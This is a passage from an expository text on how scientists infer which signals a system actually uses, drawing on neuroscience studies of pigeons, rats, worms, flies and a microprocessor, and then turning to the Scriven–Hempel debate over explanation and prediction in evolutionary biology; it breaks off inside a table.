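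Nordmann, Balay and colleagues (2025), in *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain*, exposed pigeons to magnetic fields and mapped activity across the whole brain, so they didn't have to guess where to look. The field activated neurons in the medial vestibular nuclei, which process signals from the organ of balance, and in a higher region called the caudal mesopallium. They then measured which genes were active in single cells from the semicircular canals and found a specialised type of hair cell with the molecular machinery an electrical sensor would need.

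The brain response also occurred in the dark. This rules out the light-sensitive protein only as the source of that response, although Smithsonian Magazine's *Pigeons Rely on the Earth's Magnetic Field to Navigate* reports it as ruling out the protein more generally. In LMU Munich's *An electric discovery*, David Keays, who led the work, suggests that the inner ear holds a compass that works in darkness, and says other research has found signs of a light-dependent compass in the visual system.

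A response in the brain shows that the brain carries the information, but not that the animal uses it. To show that a pigeon uses these hair cells to navigate, someone would have to disable them without affecting the bird's balance, then release it under cloud. The screen covered the whole brain but used only one stimulus, magnetism, which the researchers knew to test because of earlier experiments.

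### Neural signals that can be decoded

Researchers who record from neurons during a task often find several signals that the animal could be using. Neurons produce brief electrical pulses called spikes, which can carry information in their rate (how many occur in a given period) or their timing (when in that period they occur). A rat might use either to identify what its whiskers are touching.

*Neuronal Activity in Rat Barrel Cortex Underlying Texture Discrimination* (2007) reported that neurons in the whisker area of the cortex fired more for a rough surface than for a smooth one, starting about 11 milliseconds after their response began. This suggested that rats could tell textures apart by firing rate alone. In *Complementary Contributions of Spike Timing and Spike Rate to Perceptual Decisions*, Zuo, Safaai and colleagues (2015) also looked at timing, in five rats trained to touch a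 plate and turn left or right depending on its texture. One neuron fired at nearly the same average rate for every texture, so an observer who only counted its spikes would have missed most of the difference in its responses. It fired 5 to 10 milliseconds after contact with a plate that had grooves 4 millimetres apart, and 12 to 20 milliseconds after contact with a smooth plate.

To separate the two signals, Zuo and colleagues gave each touch two scores. The rate score was the number of spikes. For the timing score, they gave each spike a positive or negative weight according to when it came. The weights added up to zero over the whole period, so evenly spread extra spikes left the timing score unchanged. The timing was precise enough that shuffling the spikes within 2-millisecond windows destroyed a significant part of the texture information in the primary touch area.

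But the researchers could tell exactly when the whiskers met the plate, because their video had a frame for every millisecond. The parts of the rat's brain that make the decision may not have this information. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows why this matters. Suppose that two neurons both fire about 10 milliseconds after contact with a rough plate and about 20 milliseconds after contact with a smooth one, and that which neuron fires first is random. An observer with the video can add the two times since contact and work out the texture. The decision circuit has no record of the contact, so it can register only which neuron fired first, and it uses that order to send the rat left or right. The rat is therefore guessing, even though the pair of spike times carries information about both the texture and the rat's choice.

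Averages over many trials can hide this, so we need to check whether the rat tends to choose correctly on the same trials on which the signal indicates the stimulus correctly. Panzeri and colleagues therefore define intersection information, in its simplest form, as the proportion of trials on which an observer can decode the stimulus correctly from the signal *and* the animal chooses correctly. If the signal and the choice were unrelated, this proportion would be the product of the observer's and the animal's success rates. Pica and colleagues' measure, described in the opening section, expresses the same idea in bits and does not depend on choosing a decoding method.

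Suppose a rat has to tell textures apart and chooses correctly on 75 of 100 trials. An observer can decode the texture correctly on 80 of those trials from the timing of a neuron's spikes, and also on 80 from their rate.

| Signal | Decoded correctly, rat right | Decoded correctly, rat wrong | Decoded wrongly, rat right | Decoded wrongly, rat wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 70 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
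| Rate | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

An observer can decode the texture from either signal with 80% accuracy, and the rat is right on 75% of trials. By chance alone, the decoder and the rat would both be right on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of trials. When the decoder uses the rate, both are right on exactly 60%, so there is no sign that the rat uses it. When the decoder uses the timing, both are right on 70%. The rat is right on 70 of the 80 trials where the timing indicates the correct texture, but on only 5 of the 20 where it indicates the wrong one. With the rate, the rat is right three-quarters of the time whether or not the rate indicates the correct texture.

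The real rats fell between these extremes. Zuo and colleagues found that the rats did better on trials where the timing of a neuron's spikes indicated the correct texture and worse where it indicated the wrong one. Spike rate showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Pica and colleagues analysed 299 of the neurons and found that timing and rate each carried about 0.009 bits of information per neuron about the texture. But about 80% of the information in the timing informed the rats' choices, compared with about 30% for the rate.

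A signal can still score well without being used, like the robot's disconnected colour sensor. Panzeri and colleagues therefore treat such statistics as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by changing the neural activity itself. In 2013 Daniel O'Connor and colleagues did this with mice that used their whiskers to locate a pole. In their recordings, both the rate and the timing of spikes carried information about the pole's position and the mouse's choice. The researchers then took the pole away and used light to activate neurons in the same area of cortex. The mice behaved as if they had touched the pole, even when the researchers scrambled the timing of the spikes over tens of milliseconds. For this task, the mice seem to use the number of spikes and ignore their timing on that scale, even though an observer can decode information from it.

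The rats may still use timing to sense texture, which is a different task. This would be hard to test in the same way, because the timing differs even between neighbouring neurons. A flash of light that makes them all fire together would wipe out those differences. If the rat then failed to respond, we could conclude only that the flash was a poor imitation of a texture.

### Scrambling as much as possible

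Each of these experiments started with a candidate signal and tested it. In the scrambling test introduced in the opening section, Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead start with all the correlations between a system's state and its surroundings. They scramble as much of this information as they can without making the system less likely to maintain itself, and the part that has to stay intact is the meaningful information.

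Scrambling all the information at once would show only whether some of it matters. Suppose an animal knows which of two equally likely places contains food, and its internal state also carries 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. Total scrambling harms the animal, but we can't tell from this which of the 1,001 bits was responsible. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore use partial scrambling. They merge some states of the surroundings, so that the system can no longer tell those states apart, and check whether the system does any worse. They then look for the harmless merger that leaves the least information.

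They try this on a simulated agent that lives in a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one step of itself, so if the food is in location 2, 3 or 4 it can eat at once. Merging those three locations costs it nothing. It needs to distinguish only "far left", "near" and "far right", which have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the information that remains is

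$$-0.6\log_2 0.6-2\times 0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 1.37\ \text{bits}$$

The method therefore also identifies which distinctions make up the information, and these differ from the five that an outside theorist would probably have written down. If the agent steps left for food in location 2 and right for food in location 4, that difference still counts as information used. One could find the information used by applying the same procedure to behaviour instead of survival, merging as many states as possible without changing the behaviour. For Hans, that would leave little more than the times at which the questioner's head went down and came up.

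One obstacle to using this on real animals is that the answer may not be unique. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system that knows about several equally good sources of food but has time to reach only one. Knowing about any one source is enough, so there are several minimal sets of information and no fact about which is the meaningful one. A pigeon on a sunny day may be in a similar position, because it can lose either the sun or the magnetic field and still find its direction.

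The other obstacle is that merging can only remove distinctions the theorist has already drawn. If the theorist describes the agent's world as five locations and leaves out the wind, scrambling the locations won't reveal that the agent also responds to the wind. Even a modest description takes a lot of work to test, because there are 52 ways to merge five states and 115,975 ways to merge ten.

### Testing cues that nobody has named

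If changing one factor changes an animal's behaviour, that is good evidence that the animal uses that factor, provided nothing else changed with it. Pfungst at first seemed able to interrupt Hans by shouting, but once he learned to shout without moving, Hans took no notice.

When disrupting a cue doesn't change an animal's behavior, the result is harder to interpret. Keeton's magnets made no difference in sunshine, so someone who had tested only on sunny days would have concluded that pigeons don't use the magnetic field. To show that an animal never uses a cue, a researcher would have to remove it under every combination of the other cues. With ten cues, each present or absent, there are 512 combinations of the other nine.

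Pfungst's first experiment avoided much of this difficulty. By making sure that nobody present knew the answer, he removed every cue that depended on somebody's knowing it, including any he had not thought of. A telltale sound, smell or change in breathing would have disappeared along with the head movements. When Hans then failed, Pfungst could conclude that the horse relied on some cue of this kind before he had any idea what it was. The large blinkers narrowed the possibilities to things that Hans could see. Interventions like these can therefore provide some evidence about completeness, because the experimenter doesn't need to list every possible cue.

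Pfungst also made the movement himself and checked that it was enough to control the horse's tapping. If a cue that the experimenter controls determines the number of taps every time, no differences between those trials remain for another cue to explain. Pfungst saw no need to test the remaining senses. However, 26 successes in 26 trials are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. More successful trials would lower that upper limit, but never to zero.

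Conditions that stayed the same throughout the tests leave a larger gap in the model. With one questioner, a model that lists only head movements predicts Hans's taps very well. But when the psychologist Carl Stumpf and Pfungst stood beside Hans, each thinking of a different number, Hans tapped Pfungst's number in all ten tests. On another day a visiting count asked the questions while von Osten stood behind him, and Hans answered even 7 × 7 correctly, with his eyes on von Osten. The model therefore needs another variable for whose movements Hans follows, and Pfungst discovered this only because he varied who was present. He did not vary the magnetic field in the courtyard, and had no reason to, so his records, as with the sealed machine, also fit a rival model in which changing the field would have changed the horse's behavior.

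We must decide what to write on the list of cues. Raising an arm or a placard also stopped Hans. Raising the eyebrows seemed to work, but Pfungst could not tell whether his head had moved slightly at the same time. Sideways movements had no effect, and neither did a head movement that went up and back in a curve. The single entry "a quick upward movement at about the height of the questioner's head" covers most of this and applies to endlessly many movements, so a finite list can cover a great deal. But a list of what Hans used in his exhibitions might leave out the raised arm, since he would respond to it but seldom saw it there. Similarly, when researchers impose patterns of activity on a brain, Panzeri and colleagues correct for this by weighting each pattern by how often it occurs naturally.

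An experimenter can show, within some margin of error, that a list of cues is complete for one ability under the conditions she has varied. This is easier with a horse that depends on a single kind of cue than with an animal that can switch to others. If pigeons that can't see the sun and are wearing magnets to disrupt their magnetic compass sometimes still head for home, they may be using a cue that nobody has removed, or the magnets may not have worked. Releasing them again with the same magnets would not show which explanation is right.

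## A worm with a complete wiring diagram

An observer who opens a black box can count its parts, trace the connections between them and record from each one. This ought to help her find missing variables, because anything that guides the system's behaviour must have some effect inside it. We can check this in an animal whose neurons biologists have already counted.

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. Its hermaphrodites have 302 neurons, which are the same from one worm to the next, so biologists have named each one. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between them, known as a connectome. The work took a decade, during which researchers traced neurons through printed electron-microscope images with felt-tip pens (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026). The map still had a major gap in the ventral cord, the nerve that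 runs along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, early attempts to complete the map assumed without justification that a few neurons were typical of the rest. Biologists have since mapped several more worms, and the map now includes about 2,300 synaptic connections.

### What the map leaves out

A connectome looks like the kind of finite list that an outside model needs. It records chemical synapses, narrow gaps across which one neuron releases a transmitter onto another. The worm's connectome also records gap junctions, where electrical current passes directly between cells. It gives the number of contacts between each pair of cells.

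The wiring diagram, or connectome, doesn't record how strong or fast a signal is, and it doesn't always show whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. A modeller can guess the strength from the number of contacts and the sign from the genes active in each cell, but the guess may be wrong. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases another substance. A connectome is also a snapshot of one animal, so it doesn't show what changes when the animal learns. It also omits any signal that doesn't pass through a synapse or a gap junction.

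### Stimulating one neuron at a time

To find out how signals travel, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They focused a laser on a spot the size of a single neuron for up to half a second while a microscope recorded the other neurons in the head. Thirty seconds later they stimulated another neuron, chosen mostly at random. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each, and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

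In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. This is a minimum, since the statistical test was strict and the data for many pairs were inconclusive. Many other pairs clearly showed no response, including a large fraction of those directly connected on the map.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the neuron's response can't be predicted from its direct connections alone. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the connection strengths from synapse counts, the signs from gene activity and the timing from common assumptions, then stimulated each simulated neuron in turn. Real responses did tend to be larger where the simulation predicted large ones, but the overall agreement was poor. The simulation's R² was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response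 for every pair of neurons.

This was likely because the simulation had the right connections with the wrong strengths, or because it lacked some connections. Randi and colleagues tested the first possibility by fitting the strengths and signs to their measurements without adding connections. The agreement improved but remained poor.

### Signals outside the synapses

They then looked for missing connections. Besides the transmitters that cross synapses, neurons release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that can drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. A map of synapses does not show these signals.

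The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would barely respond to it. All three responded strongly. On the wiring map, the shortest routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single contacts found in only one of four mapped worms. But all three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

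Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein neurons need to release the contents of dense-core vesicles, the packets that hold neuropeptides and some other signalling substances. The three responses to RID became weaker or disappeared, and a smaller proportion of pairs of neurons across the head responded. The map omits signalling through these vesicles, and the simulation fitted the mutants, which lacked it, better than it had fitted normal worms, though still poorly.

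A search through all the pairs found 53 that reliably responded in normal worms and reliably did not in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. Their signals were about as fast as the others, and some took less than a second, although neuropeptides were better known for slow effects on how excitable a neuron is. The search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses, so the number that signal outside them could be higher. But the mutants had lacked the protein all their lives, so some of the differences might come from how they developed.

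The worms were also held still under the microscope, and the strain moves slowly even when free. Some connections may work only in other conditions, such as when the animal is crawling or hungry. Tests can miss the effect of a variable that never changes, as they did with Clever Hans.

Biologists already knew that the synaptic map left these signals out. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had used gene activity to map some of the routes these signals could take. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) presented a larger draft map. It links one neuron to another if the first makes a neuropeptide, the second has a receptor that the peptide activates at low concentrations, and the two are close enough. In the stricter version, two neurons are close enough if both have fibres in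 the same nerve bundle.

Even that version contains about 31,000 links, or 34% of the 90,902 possible one-way links among 302 neurons. The synaptic map contains about 2,300, or 2.5%. Only about 5% of the peptide links join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. The pair of neurons called CAN has no chemical synapses and looks almost cut off on the synaptic map, but peptide links connect it in both directions with the rest of the nervous system.

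These links *could* carry a signal, but a neuron with the right receptor may rarely be exposed to enough of the peptide to respond, so the draft probably overstates what the worm uses. The mutants are better evidence of use, but for far fewer pairs. Together, the two studies show that a model with every neuron and every synapse still lacked a channel of information. A modeller can fix this omission by adding the peptides and their receptors.

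### A good fit without the missing channel

A later paper, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, revised in May 2026, complicates this. It describes a model in which signals pass only where the connectome has synapses, with strengths fitted to recordings of stimulated worms. In worms left out of the fitting, the model's responses matched the measured ones 92% as well as two sets of measurements matched each other. Models with shuffled connections did much worse, and adding connections absent from the connectome did not improve the model.

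Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from not knowing how strong the connections were. Randi and colleagues had also fitted connection strengths, but with a different model and simplifying assumptions. The real wiring clearly contains a lot of information about where signals go.

The peptides may still be important. Suppose neuron A affects neuron C through a peptide, and the map also has a weak path from A to B to C. The fitting procedure can strengthen that path until the model correctly predicts how C responds to stimulating A, so adding a direct link from A to C doesn't improve the prediction. But the model without the link also implies that destroying B would stop C from responding to A, whereas in the real worm C would still respond. Stimulating single neurons in normal worms can't distinguish this model from one with the direct link. Blocking the release of peptides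 can, and for pairs such as RID and URX, the results from the mutants favour the peptide.

The model therefore makes successful conditional predictions only about the kind of intervention that supplied its data. To make predictions about the mutants, it would need a variable for vesicle release, which a list of synapses doesn't contain.

### Wiring plus a task: the fly's visual system

Predicting neural activity from wiring has worked better in the fruit fly. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted how individual types of neuron respond to light and motion, though it was built without any recordings of neural activity.

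The model covers 64 types of neuron in the pathways that detect motion. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit behind each facet of the eye, so the researchers could copy a local map across the field of view, which gave them 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, and that ten synapses between two given types are twice as strong as five. They used studies of gene activity to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. This left 734 unknown numbers: the reaction speed and resting voltage of each type, and the strength of a single synapse for each connected pair of types. Without the wiring diagram, there would have been well over a million unknowns.

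Lappalainen and colleagues set the 734 numbers by assuming that the circuit detects motion. They trained the model, together with a small second network, to estimate how each part of the scene was moving in video clips. The second network received the model's activity at only one instant at a time, so the modelled neurons had to make the comparisons between moments that detecting motion requires.

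They trained 50 versions, which ended up with different parameter values, and compared the ten that did best at the task with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether 32 types of neuron respond more to light getting brighter or darker, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The model also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons are sensitive to the direction of motion and that their main input neurons are not. It made some mistakes, such as predicting that Tm4 neurons respond to a brief flash with a rise in voltage when the voltage actually falls.

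The researchers tested what training on the task contributed by leaving it out. With the real wiring and signs but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still accurately predicted the preferences for brighter or darker light, but it predicted direction poorly. Even with training on the task, the model predicted neural activity poorly when it included only which types of neuron connect and not the detailed wiring between individual neurons.

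Even the wiring and the task together left some questions open. For T4c, a subtype of T4 that responds to upward motion, the 50 versions fell into three groups:

| What T4c responded to | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups differ by less than 0.4%. Both perform well because a circuit can detect motion with its neurons' roles reversed. In the second group, two of T4c's input types, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for brighter and darker light. A researcher can rule out the wrong groups by measuring T4c in a real fly, and thereby also determine what Mi4 and Mi9 do.

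The model's task came from knowledge outside the wiring diagram. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection because decades of experiments had shown that these pathways detect motion. That choice in effect specified what information the circuit uses and left training to find how the circuit uses it. The same approach would not work for a circuit whose function is unknown.

Their model also leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, the slower chemical adjustment of how neurons behave. It still gives a mechanism for direction sensitivity that agrees with experiments, in which excitation reaches T4 quickly and inhibition from neighbouring points arrives late. So how much an omission matters can depend on which ability the model is meant to explain.

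The fly's sparse wiring probably helped. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they knew every neuron's true activity. They rebuilt each network from its task and a map of its connections, without knowing the connection strengths. The median correlation between the rebuilt neurons' activity and the true activity was 0.85 when a network had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80%. If this carries over to living animals, a network as dense as the worm's peptide links would be harder to reconstruct from a map and a task than one as sparse as its synapses.

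### Models of whole brains

Researchers have since scaled these methods up to whole brains. The connectome of an adult female fly has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses. A model by Philip Shiu and colleagues simulates all of it with a single fitted parameter. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the model's accuracy at 91% on 164 predictions. *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses* (2025) describes a model that uses the wiring and recorded responses to predict how neurons across the fly's brain respond to images, more accurately than earlier models.

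The *State of Brain Emulation Report* also covers artificial networks that forecast the worm's neural activity from its earlier activity. They used data from 284 worms, and their forecasts were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The networks include neither the worm's sensory input nor its behavior, and they don't explain what the neural activity is for.

These percentages can't be used to rank the two animals because they measure different things. The fly's 91% is the proportion of separate predictions that were correct, while the worm model's 92% compares its fit with how well real measurements reproduce. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

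Good performance can also come from the wrong part of a model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. Although worms have no legs, the simulated fly walked very much like a real one.

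Brunton and colleagues built the model as a warning, and they call it biologically meaningless. All the learning took place in the added network, and they argue that a random network could have replaced the worm's connectome. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), a network with the fly's connections and one adjustable number per connection learned tasks that included adding two-digit numbers. This shows what such a network can learn, but flies presumably don't do this kind of arithmetic. Lappalainen and colleagues' model is better evidence about the animal because the real circuit performs the same task, and because the model's individual neurons matched recordings not used in training.

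### A chip with every part known

With a brain, nobody has the right answer to check an analysis against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The transistors behave predictably, so this wiring diagram was enough for a perfect simulation. Jonas and Kording could read every voltage at every moment and change anything they liked. (Researchers who study artificial neural networks have similar access.)

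The simulation predicts everything the chip does, but a list of voltages doesn't show how the chip computes. Engineers explain this in terms of larger parts. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that adds or compares them. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard analyses would lead to this account. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

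In one analysis, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. This is like a lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Disabling one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games, so some of these transistors appeared to be specific to a single game, such as *Donkey Kong*.

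Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that any program can use, so no transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. If *Donkey Kong* needs that operation to start and the other games don't, removing the transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*. This correctly shows that the transistor made a difference under those conditions, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor's function is to run that game. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been doing the same calculation at every step, but neuroscientists rarely find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain.

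Jonas and Kording also looked for tuning, as neuroscientists do when they plot how often a neuron fires against some property of what an animal sees. They counted a "spike" each time a transistor switched on, and plotted the rate of spikes against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors gave strong, smooth curves much like those of visual neurons. They present five of these transistors, none of which has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The curves probably arose because both the picture and the chip's activity differ between stages of a game. As in the example of the corridor robot's colour, the transistors carried information about brightness that the chip didn't use to control brightness.

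A chip differs from a brain in ways that could limit the comparison. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and they work in parallel with graded and noisy signals. Brains evolved, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution about generalising, but they argue that many of them should make the chip *easier* to analyse, since it is small, has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

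This answer is weaker for lesions than for tuning curves. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and the program that distinguishes *Donkey Kong* from *Space Invaders* is stored outside it, so looking for a *Donkey Kong* part in the chip was bound to fail. A worm's nervous system is not cleanly divided into hardware and program, and its neurons may well be more specialised. Jonas and Kording mention that damage to single neurons in *C. elegans* can noticeably change its behaviour. The problem with tuning curves, however, arises in brains as well as chips.

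So the chip shows that these methods can produce familiar-looking results while missing how a device works, but it can't show how often this happens with animals. To find that out, researchers have to test their inferences. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a success with Dm3 neurons in the fly's visual system. Researchers used the connectome to divide these neurons into three subtypes and predicted from the wiring alone that they belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and edges. Recordings from living flies later confirmed what the neurons do.

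Körding has since argued for collecting much more data. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) propose applying new tools to entire brains, starting with *C. elegans*. They would run several kinds of experiment on the same worm to connect molecules to neural activity, and that activity to behaviour.

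## Evolutionary biology: explaining what nobody could forecast

Researchers can stimulate the same neuron in a hundred worms and compare the results, but the history of a species happens only once, and biologists usually study it afterward. They can still often say why a species died out. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven challenged the symmetry thesis by arguing that evolutionary theory explains survival and extinction after the event, although nobody could have used it to forecast them.

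### Scriven's argument

In *The predictive capacity of biological theories*, Leconte traces the argument to the concept of fitness, which is roughly how well equipped an organism is to survive and reproduce. Fitness depends on the environment as well as the organism. White fur hides a hare in snow but makes it easy to spot once there is no more snow. To forecast which hares will have descendants in ten thousand years, a biologist would have to forecast the climate and the arrival of new predators and diseases. None of that follows from evolutionary theory. Afterwards, the biologist can find out how the environment changed and use that to explain which hares survived.

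Accidents make forecasting harder still. Scriven imagined identical twins standing in a forest when lightning kills one of them, and the other goes on to have children. The twins were equally fit, so even someone who knew everything about their bodies could not have predicted which would leave descendants, but anyone who saw the lightning can explain why only one did.

Mayr (1961), a Harvard zoologist and one of the founders of the modern theory of evolution, agreed with Scriven in *Cause and Effect in Biology*. He asked who would have predicted, looking at the reptiles of the Permian period, that most of the flourishing groups would die out and that one of the least distinguished would give rise to the mammals.

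His best-known example is a single warbler, which set off south from his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air passed over that day. Mayr called these the proximate causes. The ultimate causes were that the warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter, and that its ancestors had evolved a genetic make-up that responds to the right signals. In July, nobody could have forecast the date without forecasting the weather. But the proximate causes support a conditional prediction, which an experimenter could check by giving caged warblers shorter artificial days and cooler air. The ultimate causes took thousands of generations to work, so they are much harder to test this way.

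Scriven's point about the environment also applies to physics. Hempel observes in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that even astronomers need premises about the future as well as the present to make a forecast, for example that no unexpected comet will hit Mars before the date in question. Evolutionary biologists can almost never take such premises for granted, as astronomers nearly always can. This difference is large, but it concerns how isolated the system is, as Popper said of eclipses, and has little to do with the logic of explanation.

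The philosopher Stephen Toulmin also pointed out that Darwin's theory has great explanatory power, although no scientist has used it to predict a new species. Hempel replied by separating the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story that dinosaurs appeared and later died out describes what happened without explaining it. The theory does explain, but to account for the extinction it needs many further hypotheses about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. If those hypotheses are specific enough to make the extinction probable, anyone who had known them in time could have predicted it with the same probability. If they are not, Hempel thinks people overestimate how much they have explained. His reply keeps the symmetry thesis, but it implies that biologists have explained less of the past than most of them believe.

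### Syphilis and paresis

Scriven's most discussed example is paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. It develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small proportion of them. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection. But if she had known only about the infection, she should have predicted that he would *not* get paresis, because most such patients don't.

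Hempel denied that syphilis alone explains a patient's paresis, because paresis so rarely follows syphilis. He pointed out that only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but that buying a ticket does not explain why a man won first prize.

On this view, the doctor's explanation is incomplete, like blaming a burst tyre for the overturned car. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, compares such explanations to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which is more useful the more precisely it gives the location.

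He uses skin cancer, which only some people develop after strong ultraviolet radiation, to show how one might complete such an explanation. Suppose that these people are "radiation-sensitive", meaning that strong radiation always gives them cancer. If a patient developed cancer after the radiation, that is evidence that he was sensitive. His sensitivity and the radiation then explain the cancer completely, and a doctor who knew of both beforehand could have predicted it. Nobody can identify sensitive people in advance as long as the only test is to see who gets cancer, but someone might invent another test.

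Hempel calls such explanations self-evidencing, because the event they explain is an essential part of the evidence for one of their premises. Scriven had given other examples. We know that a man's jealousy was strong enough to make him kill his unfaithful wife only because he killed her, and that metal fatigue had gone far enough to bring down a bridge only because the bridge collapsed. Hempel argues that such explanations aren't circular. Dark lines in a star's light may be the only evidence that its atmosphere contains hydrogen, but the hydrogen still explains the lines. The explanation would be circular only if somebody used it to prove that the lines were there.

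Adolf Grünbaum, another defender of the thesis, considered why explaining the past seems so much easier than predicting the future in *Temporally-Asymmetric Principles, Parity between Explanation and Prediction, and Mechanism Versus Teleology*. He argued that, apart from a few special cases such as written forecasts, physical systems contain reliable traces only of what has already happened to them. A biologist can therefore be sure from fossils that the dinosaurs died out before she knows why, whereas an observer in the Cretaceous could not have been sure that they would. Grünbaum thought Scriven had mistaken this difference in what people can justifiably assert for a difference in what premises imply. If certain premises imply the extinction, they do so whether or not it has happened yet.

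### What is left of the symmetry thesis

Hempel divided the thesis into two claims in 1965. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, but left open the second, that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation.

The claim he left open looks false. Small white spots in the mouth, called Koplik spots, appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but the spots do not explain it. Hempel suggested that people might be reluctant to call the spots an explanation because they doubt that the fever always follows. Injecting a little of the virus locally, for example, might produce the spots without the disease. But even if the fever always followed, the spots would still be an effect of the same virus, and removing them would not lower the fever. Scriven (1969), in *Explanation in the Biological Sciences*, makes the general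 point that any reliable correlation is enough for prediction, while an explanation needs a special kind of connection, such as a causal one.

The claim he defended is harder to judge because it has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, from 1948, is that someone who had known the premises in time could have predicted the event. This is almost trivially true of explanations that are deductions, as Hempel says, and neither of Scriven's examples, the lightning and the jealous husband, counts against it.

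The strong form says that *every* adequate explanation must show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. Paresis does count against this. Hempel can reply that the patients who develop it differ in some hidden way from those who don't, which is plausible for a disease. A hidden difference is less plausible in another of Scriven's examples. Radiation sometimes produces a mutation that the organism survives, but Scriven says that on any given occasion "you have to bet that it will not". Whether radiation alters a particular gene depends partly on quantum events, and on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, no hidden condition determines how those turn out. So there may be nothing we could add to the premises to make the mutation probable. A defender of the strong form could say that we can explain only the mutation's low probability, not the mutation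 itself. But if the radiation caused the mutation, it seems odd to say that pointing to the radiation explains nothing.

It helps to ask what comparison the questioner has in mind. In his 1969 paper, Scriven makes explanation depend heavily on what the inquirer already knows and wants to know. Syphilis explains why a man got paresis when his brother, who never had syphilis, did not. It doesn't explain why he got paresis when most other people with syphilis did not, and Hempel was right to want more in that case. Similarly, the lottery ticket explains why the winner did better than a neighbour who never bought one.

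The doctor can also test her explanation, even though it doesn't make the paresis probable. It implies that people without syphilis will not develop paresis, and that curing the infection early will prevent it. After penicillin came into use in the 1940s, paresis became rare wherever doctors could treat syphilis in time. So an explanation can be good without showing that the event was likely, but it does seem to need to imply something about what would have happened if the factor it names had been different.

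### Five things biologists call prediction

Scriven and Mayr took it as obvious that evolution is unpredictable. Biologists now often claim to predict it, but they don't all mean the same thing by "predict". Hendry (2023), in *Prediction in ecology and evolution*, sorts their uses into five kinds.

| Kind | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | A future state | Which strains of flu will spread next winter |
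| Diagnosis | An unknown present state | Whether a rare species still lives in a forest |
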